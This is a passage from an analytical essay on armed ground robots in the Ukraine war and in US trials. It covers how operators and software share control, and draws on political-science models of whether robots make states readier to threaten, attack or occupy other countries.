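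404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests that Zelensky may have meant an operation north of Kharkiv in December 2025. The Wall Street Journal had watched footage of it that Ukraine supplied. About 50 flying drones and an unknown number of ground robots did the fighting, and one ground robot fired a machine gun at the Russian line. But the newspaper mentioned no surrender, and a spokesperson for the Ukrainian brigade said that soldiers found Russian bodies when they went in afterwards to secure the position.

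Russian soldiers have surrendered to flying drones since 2022, and Ukraine published instructions for doing so. A soldier who surrenders to a drone is surrendering to the people watching through its camera.

More often, robots fight alongside infantry. Makar described one such assault in *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026). One explosive robot blew up the Russian position before the assault began. Another crossed the field beside the Ukrainian soldiers and attacked when they gave it coordinates, while a third covered them with a grenade launcher. Russian artillery killed one of the soldiers, and a supply robot brought back the body.

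The largest robot assault on record seems to have failed. In November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots had attacked near Lyman. According to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, the channels counted 18 robots with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosives, and said that Russian forces had repelled them all.

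All these details come from the Russian side, which had a reason to announce a victory. But Axe, writing for a pro-Ukrainian outlet, accepts that Russian drones won (*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, 2026). He expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September Ukraine also used heavy drones to drop ground robots behind Russian lines.

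### One armed mission, step by step

Accounts from several Ukrainian units show how people and software divide the work when an armed robot drives out to guard a stretch of the front.

People do the planning. They choose a position and a route, and they study the ground in more detail than a drone pilot would need to, because a ditch or a fallen tree can stop a ground vehicle. DELTA helps them organise supply and evacuation missions. They often pick a time after dark to avoid Russian drones, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield*. The crew charges the batteries, sometimes fitting two to four to one vehicle, and loads the gun very carefully because nobody will be there to clear a jam at the front, although engineers have begun to fit some robots with remote reloading. Plans also fail when headquarters staff don't know what the machines can do. An officer of the Khartiia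 unit, who goes by Matematyk, told Ukrainska Pravda that commanders sometimes order robots to do things beyond their technical limits.

The crew then needs a control link. Radio works while the signal has a clear path, but buildings, hills, Russian jamming and Ukraine's own jammers can block it. A flying drone can relay the radio signal over a hill. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but its length limits how far the robot can go, and an explosion or a sharp obstacle can cut it. Many crews use Starlink, the satellite internet service, although the Modern War Institute reports that its terminals often deliver as little as 10 megabits per second, which results in poor video. Crews usually keep a second link in reserve.

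When a ground robot has a working link to its operator, the operator drives it. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers' Lives* describes a contest for Ukrainian military crews in late 2026, where 20 teams steered robots by remote control through mud, logs and tyres. Driving by camera is slow because it is hard to judge depth from the picture. A writer for the Modern War Institute once spent nearly 40 minutes moving a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. None of its four cameras clearly showed the ground the tracks were about to touch.

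Software is starting to take over some of the driving. In November 2026 a Ukrainian National Guard unit demonstrated a robot that drove itself almost 20 kilometres, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. The soldiers had scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional map, which the robot followed while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones. This should work well on a supply road that the unit uses every night. An assault is harder, because the soldiers can't scan ground that the enemy holds, and a map goes out of date when a shell leaves a crater.

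A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough terrain. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to a drone and one to an operator's mistake. The two figures measure different things, since a robot can turn back without being lost. They also come from different stretches of the front, and the 92nd is one of the most experienced users of ground robots, so neither figure is a reliable average for the army.

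The crew digs the robot in at its position, because drones would soon destroy it in the open. An operator chooses a sector to search, and the turret sweeps across it automatically. When image-recognition software detects movement or body heat, it starts tracking the target and alerts the operator. Flying drones also monitor the area and often detect the enemy first. The robot can stay in place like this for days, so one operator can cover three or four sectors from a shelter. The driving is mostly manual and the search for targets is partly automatic, which is almost the reverse of a robot dog with a rifle, whose legs work automatically.

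A person then decides whether to fire. The operator or a commander judges whether the figure on the screen is an enemy, and the operator works an electric trigger. The operator does little of the shooting beyond that, because software adjusts the aim for distance, wind, ammunition and the target's movement. But an operator who refuses to fire can still stop the gun. The judgement depends on the information available, which may be a blurred heat image sent over a slow connection. If the link fails at this moment, a gun that needs a human command can't fire.

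A Ukrainian grenade-launcher turret may already come closer to being an autonomous weapon. Makar said that a soldier can give it the boundaries of a wooded area, and that if infantry is moving there, the turret will "independently engage targets across that zone". This could mean two things. A soldier might learn from a drone that there are Russians in the wood and order the turret to spread grenades across it, which would make it artillery with automatic aiming. Or the turret might detect people and start firing without a further order, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The first reading is more likely, because the same Ukrainska Pravda report says that people control the firing of AI-equipped turrets, and Ukrainian officials told Washington Technology that a soldier must control everything. But a small software change could turn the first kind of turret into the second.

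At the end of a mission the robot has to get back. It may run out of ammunition before then, and no automatic way of changing a box of grenades is widely available yet. It may also run out of battery or get stuck, and people sometimes have to go out into the danger that the robot was meant to spare them. In November 2026, for example, a Getty Images photographer recorded Ukrainian soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand near Kramatorsk. After every mission the crew checks for loose bolts and damaged electronics, because driving and firing shake the vehicle badly. Serious repairs go to a brigade workshop of ten to twelve engineers, who also change radio frequencies when the Russians find a new way to jam them.

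### Lives saved and soldiers saved

Each robot on such a mission needs an operator, and usually drone pilots, planners and mechanics as well, but all of them could work somewhere safer than the front line. RAND therefore concludes that remote operation does more to save lives than to reduce the number of people needed. When a shell hits a robot, its operator survives and can drive another one. The Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* also calls the work labour-intensive, since each mission typically needs a team of soldiers.

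Some Ukrainian commanders expect much larger reductions in troops. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units using robots well could cut their need for frontline infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026, and eventually by up to 80 percent. He has done more than any other commander to promote the machines, and his forecast covers only infantry at the front. An army could meet his target by replacing every ten riflemen with a robot team of ten people, which would not reduce the number of soldiers it needs overall.

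There is better evidence that robots spare people from injury and death. Ukraine's General Staff credits robotic platforms with reducing casualties by up to 30 percent, according to the Modern War Institute. That figure is a maximum rather than an average, and the General Staff is not a neutral judge of its own policy. Still, every supply run by a robot is one that a driver or soldiers on foot did not have to make under fire.

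A government that loses fewer soldiers may find war easier to bear, which supports the premise in the argument about domination that robots make force easier to use. The war in Ukraine gives much less support to the premise that robots replace people who might refuse an order, because a robot there still depends on a crew. Robots will depend less on crews if self-driving spreads and one operator can look after many vehicles. A single operator already watches several sectors when the robots are standing still.

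Robots also can't yet do everything that infantry does. RAND points out that people can climb, jump and wade through places that wheeled and tracked robots can't cross. The Lowy Institute notes that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings. The robots' guns are also unreliable. When the 3rd Assault Brigade and a Ukrainian institute tested armed robots with live ammunition, robots from only five of the 13 manufacturers passed.

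### Russia's robots

Russia uses ground robots for the same jobs. TechRadar's *Not 300 but almost* cites reports that Russia has 32 types and has sent at least 20 of them into active combat, although nobody has confirmed how many armed ones it uses. The Lowy Institute says that Russian use rose sharply in the winter of 2025 and that Russia has plans for vehicles that launch small attack drones.

Ukraine's figures for Russian ground robot losses conflict. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count is only 3,213 since 2022. The figure of over 4,000 may include robots that Ukraine did not destroy or hit more than once. Either way, Russia has thousands of these vehicles, and they are as vulnerable to drones as Ukraine's are.

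### Robot dogs and humanoids

Legged robots have a much smaller role. RAND explains that armies prefer wheels and tracks because they are simple and cheap and spare parts are easy to find. These advantages matter to an army that expects to lose thousands of robots. Armed robot dogs have appeared mainly in exercises and trials. In 2024, Chinese soldiers brought robot dogs with rifles on their backs to a joint exercise in Cambodia, and the US Army took a robot dog with a rifle in a computer-assisted turret to Saudi Arabia to test it against drones. Like the American Marines' earlier test with a rocket launcher, these events show that a walking robot can carry a weapon, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform under enemy fire.

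Humanoids are at an even earlier stage. Companies hope to sell them as soldiers, but no army depends on them yet. The American start-up Foundation holds $24 million in US government contracts and has sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine. That is enough for a trial, but tiny compared with the more than 22,000 ground robots Ukraine ordered in about half a year. The US Army is running a humanoid competition in 2026 to find out what the machines can do before deciding whether to buy any.

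### American trials and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States has fewer ground robots in combat than Ukraine but is testing ones that are more autonomous. DARPA's RACER programme developed software that drives vehicles off-road at speed without a person steering. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), an Army engineer brigade used one of the programme's heavy vehicles to practise breaking through obstacles at Fort Hood, Texas, in October 2025, and the programme was nearly over by January 2026.

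Overland AI, a Seattle company, took two self-driving vehicles to a military exercise in Morocco in 2026. The company said the vehicles crossed ditches, earth banks and minefields (Military Aerospace, *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*, 2026). Exercises are a harder test than a company's own track, but the organisers build the obstacles and nobody tries to destroy the vehicles.

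Some American trials also leave out the person who approves each shot. At an event called Operation Jailbreak, six companies combined their products in under a week into a pair of ground robots that could detect and engage aerial threats with no human in the targeting loop, and demonstrated them to the Secretary of the Army, according to Defence Blog's *Six companies built an autonomous hunter-killer robot in under a week*. Phalanx guns have defended ships in a similar way since the 1980s. Shooting at drones is easier to automate than shooting at people, because a drone is rarely civilian and can't surrender. But an army could use the same radar, software and gun mount against other targets.

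In September 2026 the Pentagon set out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop autonomous and robotic capabilities across all the armed services, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a November 30 memo that sets the first deadlines. The command is supposed to begin work by October 1, 2027. The plan does not settle how much American robots will decide for themselves, but it would give one headquarters a reason to move robots from scattered trials into use by ordinary units, as Ukraine's special robot units have done since 2024.

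## Do robots make governments readier to threaten or attack other countries?

Ground robots in Ukraine spare the soldiers of a country defending itself. A government that wanted to attack another country could also use robots to spare its soldiers, and many critics fear that this would make war more common. In a democracy, soldiers' deaths turn voters against a war and the leaders who started it. If machines take most of the losses, leaders have less to fear from voters and can use force over smaller matters.

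Barack Obama, who as president used drones to track and kill suspected militants, shared this fear. He warned that a later president could carry on perpetual wars, "and a lot of them covert, without any accountability or democratic debate" (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016, *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*).

If robots let a state attack with little loss to itself, it may also get its way by threats alone, without a war. Threats matter as much to domination as wars do, because a country that must give way whenever a stronger one insists has lost control of its own choices.

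### What a cheaper war is worth

The political scientist James Fearon built a model that links the cost of war to what a state can demand. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a costly gamble. An attacker and a defender dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and the whole of it counts as 1. If they fight, the attacker gets everything with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. The war costs it c either way. On average, war is therefore worth this much to the attacker:

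p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c = p − c

The attacker will not accept a settlement worth less than p − c. The defender, whose own cost is d, would rather fight than let the attacker have more than p + d. Both sides prefer any division between those two limits to war.

Fearon measures costs against the value of what is in dispute. A cost of 0.2 means the war would cost the attacker a fifth of what the whole territory is worth to it. The same number of dead soldiers is therefore a higher cost in a quarrel over an empty island than in a fight for national survival.

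Suppose the attacker holds 0.6 of the territory, has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, and would suffer losses worth 0.2. War is worth 0.5 to it, less than the 0.6 it holds, so the defender can ignore its threats. If robots then replace enough soldiers to cut those losses to 0.05, the attacker is no more likely to win, but war is now worth 0.65 to it and its threat to attack becomes credible.

This need not lead to war. If the defender's own cost of fighting is 0.1, it would let the attacker have up to 0.8 rather than fight. It can keep the peace by offering 0.65 or slightly more, though an attacker that bargains hard might push the offer close to 0.8. Either way, the border moves and nobody dies, so counting wars would miss this effect of the robots completely.

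### Why a war might still start

Fearon argues that rational governments can go to war because they don't know enough about each other or can't make their promises believable. Both problems change when governments can use force with fewer losses.

An attacker rarely knows how much the defender is prepared to suffer. It can't find out by asking, because every defender has a reason to exaggerate. In Fearon's model, the attacker seizes a share of what is in dispute, and the defender decides whether to fight over it. Seizing more benefits the attacker if the defender gives way, but it also makes the defender more likely to fight.

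For example, the attacker may know only that the defender's cost lies somewhere between 0 and 0.3, with every value equally likely. It then does best to take p + (0.3 − c)/2. With a war cost of 0.2, it takes 0.75, and the chance that the defender fights is about 17 percent. If robots lower its cost to 0.05, it takes 0.825, and that chance rises to about 42 percent. An attacker with a cost of 0.3 or more would take only 0.7 and run no risk. Fearon proves more generally that, for a broad range of beliefs about the defender's costs, some risk of war remains once the attacker's own cost is low enough.

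A government may reject a demand if conceding would weaken it in the next dispute and it does not trust the other side's promise to ask for nothing more. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands that he apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. The Winter War followed. A country with a growing robot army would also have trouble convincing others that it would stop at one concession, since it could come back the next year with a larger demand.

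A country's rivals might also attack before its robots were ready. German leaders accepted a serious risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing power, though Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

### When the defender has robots too

So far only the attacker in the example has had robots. The table adds cases in which both sides have them. The attacker starts with 0.6 in every case.

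| Case | Attacker's chance of winning | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Value of war to the attacker | Most the defender would let it have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Attacker has robots | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Both have robots, same odds | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Both have robots, which help the defence | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

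If robots reduce both sides' losses from war without changing the odds of winning, the attacker can still make a credible threat but can gain less from it. If robots also make defence easier, the attacker can expect to end up with less by fighting than it already has, so the defender can ignore the threat again. The same happens if the defender's machines can strike the attacker's bases and cities, because the attacker's expected losses then rise again. Whether robots protect weak states therefore depends on whether those states have them and whether the machines are better at defending than attacking.

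Lowering the costs of war for both sides creates a separate danger, because it narrows the range of deals both would accept. That range is as wide as the two costs added together, so in the table it shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. This leaves little room for disagreement about who would win. Suppose the attacker puts its chances at 0.8 and the defender puts them at 0.65. With costs of 0.05 each, the attacker insists on at least 0.75 and the defender will concede no more than 0.70, so they fight. With costs of 0.2 each, both would have accepted any deal between 0.60 and 0.85.

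Robots could make such disagreements more common. Governments can count a rival's tanks from satellite pictures, but a robot force's performance depends heavily on software, which its owner has strong reasons to hide.

### Voters who bear little of the cost

In Fearon's model, each state has a single cost of war. In a real country, the people who choose the government and the people who pay for its wars may be different. Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* that this difference can make democracies aggressive.

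Caverley, a political scientist, starts with the voter of median income, who earns more than one half of the electorate and less than the other. Politicians need this voter to win. An army that relies on expensive equipment rather than large numbers of soldiers doesn't need to conscript the voter's family, and if taxes fall mostly on the rich, it doesn't cost the voter much money either. The voter can then favour wars that do the country as a whole more harm than good. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the losses. Caverley expects the effect to be strongest in unequal countries and in small wars of choice against much weaker opponents.

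France shifted the burden in a similar way in Algeria in the 1950s. Between 1955 and 1957 it increased its troops there two and a half times, but its spending on the war rose nearly eightfold. Algerian recruits made up 90 percent of the units that policed the countryside. In September 1957, 51 percent of French respondents called the war the country's most important problem, but only 9 percent said it was the most important one for themselves and their families. Similarly, in 2011, after a decade of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, half of Americans polled said the wars had made very little difference to their lives.

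Robots would take this further, since they replace soldiers with something taxpayers buy. Voters might prefer robots even if they fight worse than soldiers. In *The Myth of Military Myopia* (2009), Caverley argues that American voters supported a firepower-heavy strategy in Vietnam because its lower cost to them outweighed the lower chance of winning. The bargaining model gives the same result. For example, war is worth 0.5 with soldiers who have a 0.7 chance of victory at a cost of 0.2, but 0.55 with robots that have a 0.6 chance at a cost of 0.05.

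Caverley adds that an aggressive democracy may not have to fight, because weak states often give in to its threats.

Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016), discussing Caverley's book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*, question whether the median voter has this much influence. Lake points out that studies of other kinds of government spending give relatively little support to the economic theory behind the argument, in which poorer voters make the rich pay for what they want. Payroll and consumption taxes fall on ordinary people too, and the rich have other ways to influence policy. Coyne gives more weight to special interests. He describes how the arms company Northrop Grumman used lobbyists and political connections to keep one of its large drones in production after members of the Air Force had suggested dropping it.

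Lake also thinks autocracies probably remain more aggressive than democracies, because an autocrat can make the poor fight and pay. If so, robots would change an autocrat's decisions about foreign wars less than a democratic leader's, because a ruler who already ignores casualties gains little from avoiding them.

### How the public reacts to safer weapons

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke tested whether safer weapons make people more willing to support an attack. They recruited over 3,000 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. Depending on the version, the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its purpose was to hit terrorists, to punish a state that threatened oil shipments, to stop mass killings, or to save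 a government from violent overthrow. There were 12 versions, each read by about 300 randomly assigned participants.

The readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They preferred drones to ground troops for all four purposes, and to piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. On a four-point scale, average support was just below "somewhat approve" for the most popular option and still above "somewhat disapprove" for the least popular. Replacing ground troops with drones raised support by about as much as the gap between men's and women's support. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war, but would not make an unpopular war popular.

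Even this may overstate the effect, because a reader who learns that the president has chosen drones may guess other things about the mission, such as that the area is too dangerous for troops. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) ran three new experiments in which they led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used. Support for the attack was then the same for both. The result is especially persuasive because it corrects Walsh's own earlier work.

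The weather story separates the effect of the weapon itself from the effect of what people infer from a leader's choice of it. Outside an experiment, leaders do choose their weapons, so a president who announces a drone strike may still gain some support because people assume the operation will stay small.

More autonomy might change who gets the blame when something goes wrong. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans that varied how much a drone did by itself. Autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was. But when a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the human operator less if the machine was more autonomous. This finding doesn't show whether they would also excuse the leader who ordered the attack, which matters more for decisions about war.

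The public is wary of machines that kill by themselves, though not of military AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from studying satellite pictures to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and the fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country.

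People who saw AI as beneficial to society supported its military use most, followed by people with hawkish views on military force. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they regarded military AI as dangerous but necessary.

In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

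In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 survey of 2,500 Americans, respondents who viewed militarism and US hegemony favourably were more likely to support lethal autonomous weapons. This gives critics of American empire some evidence that the weapons appeal to people who want the United States to lead the world by force. But it doesn't show that the weapons create this wish, and people may simply support whatever would make their country stronger.

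In an experiment in the same study, participants who learned that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons became more supportive of the weapons. But their support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield did not change. A government could therefore win support for building robots by pointing to a rival's programme, even if it had no plan to attack anyone.

### Are cheap threats believable?

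Public opinion only matters if leaders listen to it. A threat also has to convince the government it is aimed at, and a threat to use robots can be less convincing because the attacker risks less.

According to Fearon, a threat is informative only if a less determined state would hesitate to make it. Such a state would hesitate to send troops to a border, because doing so costs money and puts the leader's reputation at stake. Sending robots may show only that the government is willing to lose some robots.

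The political scientist Amy Zegart disagrees. Between 2015 and 2017 she surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers studying at two American military colleges. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she concluded that threats can be highly credible even when they demand little sacrifice from the attacker. Wars have grown longer, so a target has to consider whether the attacker will keep fighting, as well as whether it will start. An attacker that loses no people can continue for years. Zegart expects such threats to work best when only one side has armed drones.

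Fearon and Zegart are partly describing different situations. If the target doubts that the attacker cares enough to start a fight, an expensive signal helps. If the target expects an attack but hopes the attacker will tire, cheap weapons are more frightening. The second situation is common when a strong state confronts a weak one. Still, Zegart surveyed officers, who may not react as a government under threat would, and she asked about advanced drones that were still in development. She also expects drones to lose some of their power to coerce as other countries develop countermeasures.

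### What states have done with drones

Horowitz and colleagues looked at the drones that armies had in 2016 and were more sceptical. Those drones worked well against militants in places without sophisticated air defences, such as Yemen and the tribal regions of Pakistan. They were too slow and vulnerable to make a threat convincing against a state that had air defences. Horowitz and colleagues thought surveillance drones might even prevent wars over disputed borders by making surprise attacks harder. They expected drones to have the greatest effects inside countries, where autocrats could use them against their own people.

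Later wars have made part of this assessment outdated. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* reports that armed drones played a dominant and perhaps decisive role in wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, and argues that simple drones make conflict tempting and cheap. However, drones could have played that role without causing the wars.

Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019), a political scientist and former US Air Force officer, argues in *Remote Controlled Restraint* that drones lead states to launch military operations more often but make those operations less likely to grow into larger conflicts. A government that loses a drone has no dead pilot to avenge. Drones also gather information that helps leaders respond in a measured way.

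In his clearest example, from October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacked a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with air-defence missiles to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. A jet is also a more valuable and more public loss than a drone, so the pilot's death may not explain the whole difference in Russia's response.

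Lin-Greenberg found the same pattern in the Cold War, when the United States usually refused to acknowledge the drones that China and the Soviet Union shot down. It often protested when it lost crewed aircraft, and after North Korea shot down a Navy reconnaissance plane in 1969, it mobilised forces on a large scale. He also ran experiments with members of the public and the military, and war games in which some officers operated drones and others operated crewed aircraft. These and his study of Israeli drone operations strongly supported his theory.

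This restraint is less reassuring for a weak country. A strong state that can send drones across a border with little danger of a wider war can do so repeatedly. Lin-Greenberg's cases mostly concern governments that lost a machine, whereas a country whose people die in a robot attack has as much reason to retaliate as after any other attack. If it is too weak to retaliate, its people may experience domination even though the attacker sees stability. In a later book, which Space Daily quotes, Lin-Greenberg warns of moral hazard and says that the "remote revolution" does not prevent war.

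There is little statistical evidence across countries. *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024), a master's thesis, compared small states with and without combat drones from 2000 to 2020. Hung expected drones either to reduce conflict by deterring attackers or to increase it by emboldening their owners, but found no direct link in either direction. This counts against a large effect, but states don't acquire drones at random. A threatened state may buy them because it expects a war, which could hide a deterrent effect. The statistics also stop before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which Hung discusses only as a case study. And because they count conflicts, they would miss cases where a small state conceded without one.

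### How much of this applies to ground robots?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns aircraft, but ground robots could have a larger effect on the decision to attack. Pilots were already fairly safe when they bombed opponents without air defences, so replacing them with drones spared few lives. Ground robots would replace the infantry, whose deaths Walsh and Schulzke's readers most expected. If a president could send robots to take a town with no more risk than a drone strike, one of the main political objections to a ground attack would disappear, though the robots might not be able to hold the town afterwards.

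Today's ground robots are far from offering this. A drone can fly over a border and return the same day, while a ground robot has to reach the border by truck, ship or aircraft and needs a crew to charge, load and repair it. The operator of the Ukrainian machine-gun robot that guarded an intersection in 2025 was about 10 kilometres away. In an invasion, an operator at that distance would be inside the country under attack. Satellite links could let operators work from further away, but mechanics would still have to stay close to the machines.

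Ground robots are also harder to ignore than drones. Russia could deny that the drone over Turkey was its own, and Turkey could treat the matter as closed. A column of armed robots on a foreign road is an invasion, even with no soldiers in it, so Lin-Greenberg's evidence of restraint probably doesn't apply. A government might find it easier to order such an attack than to send soldiers, but still face the same war afterwards.

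## Could a robot army conquer a country and hold it?

A government that finds it easier to order an invasion still has to win it and then control the country. European states did both with small armies in the nineteenth century, which is the best historical evidence that new machines can reduce the number of soldiers needed for conquest.

### How machines made colonial conquest cheap

By one estimate, Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914. Daniel Headrick cites the estimate in *Imperialism and Technology* and complains that most of his fellow historians asked why Europeans wanted empires but took for granted that they had the means to get them.

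Headrick studied the means of European imperial expansion, and three mattered most. Steam-powered gunboats could enter shallow rivers that sailing ships could not. Quinine protected Europeans against malaria, one of the diseases that had kept them out of most of Africa for four centuries. New rifles and machine guns let small forces beat much larger ones, and Headrick credits these weapons with making expansion "cheap, easy, and rapid".

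The battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, shows how unequal the fighting could be. In September 1898 General Kitchener led 25,800 men against perhaps 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which then ruled the country. According to British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*, Kitchener had 44 Maxim machine guns, 24 of them on river steamers. Most of the Sudanese carried spears, swords or outdated rifles, and they attacked into overwhelming fire. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* counts 48 dead and 434 wounded on Kitchener's side and about 10,000 Sudanese casualties. Oxford University Press' *Winston Churchill’s account of the Battle of Omdurman* puts the Sudanese dead alone at 10,000, which would be about 200 for each of Kitchener's. The Mahdist state collapsed, and Britain and Egypt took control of Sudan.

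Machine guns reduced the number of men Britain needed for this victory, but it still needed many willing soldiers. About two-thirds of Kitchener's troops were Egyptian or Sudanese, and he could not have won without them.

Headrick also describes places where better weapons failed or hardly mattered. The British conquest of India owed more to tactics and organisation than to weapons. Afghans defeated the British in the first half of the nineteenth century, and France conquered Algeria only with great difficulty. Around 1900, the peoples Europeans were attacking began to acquire modern guns and learn European tactics. Aircraft then seemed likely to restore the Europeans' advantage. But after 1945, insurgents defeated France, the Soviet Union and the United States in mountains, forests, wetlands and cities, even though all three dominated the air.

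In *Power over Peoples*, Headrick gives two reasons for such failures. A technology works only in particular environments, and the society under attack may respond in ways the invader didn't expect. He concludes that "power over nature may be permanent, but power over people is often ephemeral". A robot that can cross a minefield gives its owner power over the ground, but the people who live there can still change how they fight.

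### Robots as soldiers of an American empire

Shaw thinks robots could help the United States keep its power abroad for much longer. The country has often paid others to fight for it, as when the CIA funded Afghan guerrillas in the 1980s and the Pentagon spent billions on private contractors in Iraq. Shaw argues that robots could take over this role, since they don't bleed or need health care, and that companies would profit from selling them.

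He expects future drones to be small, cheap and numerous. Each drone in a swarm would follow simple rules, as birds in a flock do, so the swarm could lose many drones and keep attacking. It could also enter corridors and alleys too narrow for large drones.

Drones also change which bases an army needs. In 2015 the anthropologist David Vine estimated that the United States had about 800 bases in 80 countries. Shaw expected small airfields, such as Chabelley in Djibouti, to replace many of the large bases that house soldiers. In this "Roboworld", as he called it, American pilots could strike distant people who could not strike back.

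Shaw worries that citizens in a democracy would no longer have a say in decisions about killing. Soldiers can protest against a war, and their families can vote against the leaders who started it, but robots can't protest and have no families to vote. He expects that robots will eventually choose targets themselves while people only supervise.

The historian Alfred McCoy, whom Shaw quotes, argued in 2012 that an American force directed through a robotic information network might create "something akin to an endless American empire". He predicted that by 2020 the United States would combine aerospace weapons, cyber warfare and digital surveillance into a grid around the earth that could blind a whole army or kill "a single insurgent in field or favela".

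No such grid existed in 2020. In August 2021 the Taliban retook Kabul after almost twenty years of American surveillance and air attack. Drones released 56 percent of the weapons the US Air Force used in Afghanistan in 2015, up from 5 percent in 2011. They let the United States continue attacking after most of its soldiers had left, but could not keep its Afghan allies in power.

Shaw presented his future as a possibility rather than a forecast, and part of it has come true. Huge numbers of cheap drones now make it dangerous to move anywhere near the front in Ukraine. But Ukraine's and Russia's armies use them most, and people still steer most of the ground robots there. The small bases have also proved easy to lose. Shaw counted Niger among the outposts of the American drone network in Africa, but in 2024 the country's military rulers told the American forces to leave, and they left.

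In *Empire in an age of robots and drones*, Shaw asks whether the withdrawal of American troops under President Obama meant that the American empire was fading or only changing. He answers that it was changing from relying on labour to relying on machines. By writing about an "empire", Shaw connects drones to a longer history and draws attention to the runways, satellites and agreements with host governments that they depend on.

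The word "empire" makes it easy to confuse the power to strike a country with the power to rule it. Doyle's definition of empire requires control over who rules, which the United States plainly did not have in Niger. Pettit's idea of domination describes drone warfare better, because someone living under an armed drone in Yemen is at the mercy of people who do not govern the country and whom no one there can reach.

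### How many robots would an occupation need?

To conquer a country, an army has to defeat its organised forces and capture its main cities, which can take weeks. The army then has to maintain a presence for years wherever people live in order to occupy the country.

Quinlivan (1995) argues in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* that the size of an occupying force should depend on the number of inhabitants rather than the number of guerrillas. Only a small part of the force hunts guerrillas. The rest protects people where they live, controls movement and stops food and money from reaching the insurgents. When he compared past operations, he counted soldiers and police together.

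| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after the first months of occupation | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 |
| Ordinary policing in the United States, 1990s | 2.3 |
| Indian campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab | 5.7 |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
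| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | about 20 |

Germany needed about as many occupiers per head as America needed police, because hardly anyone resisted. Malaya and Northern Ireland needed roughly nine times as many, 20 per 1,000 residents, and people often treat that figure as the standard for an occupation that meets resistance.

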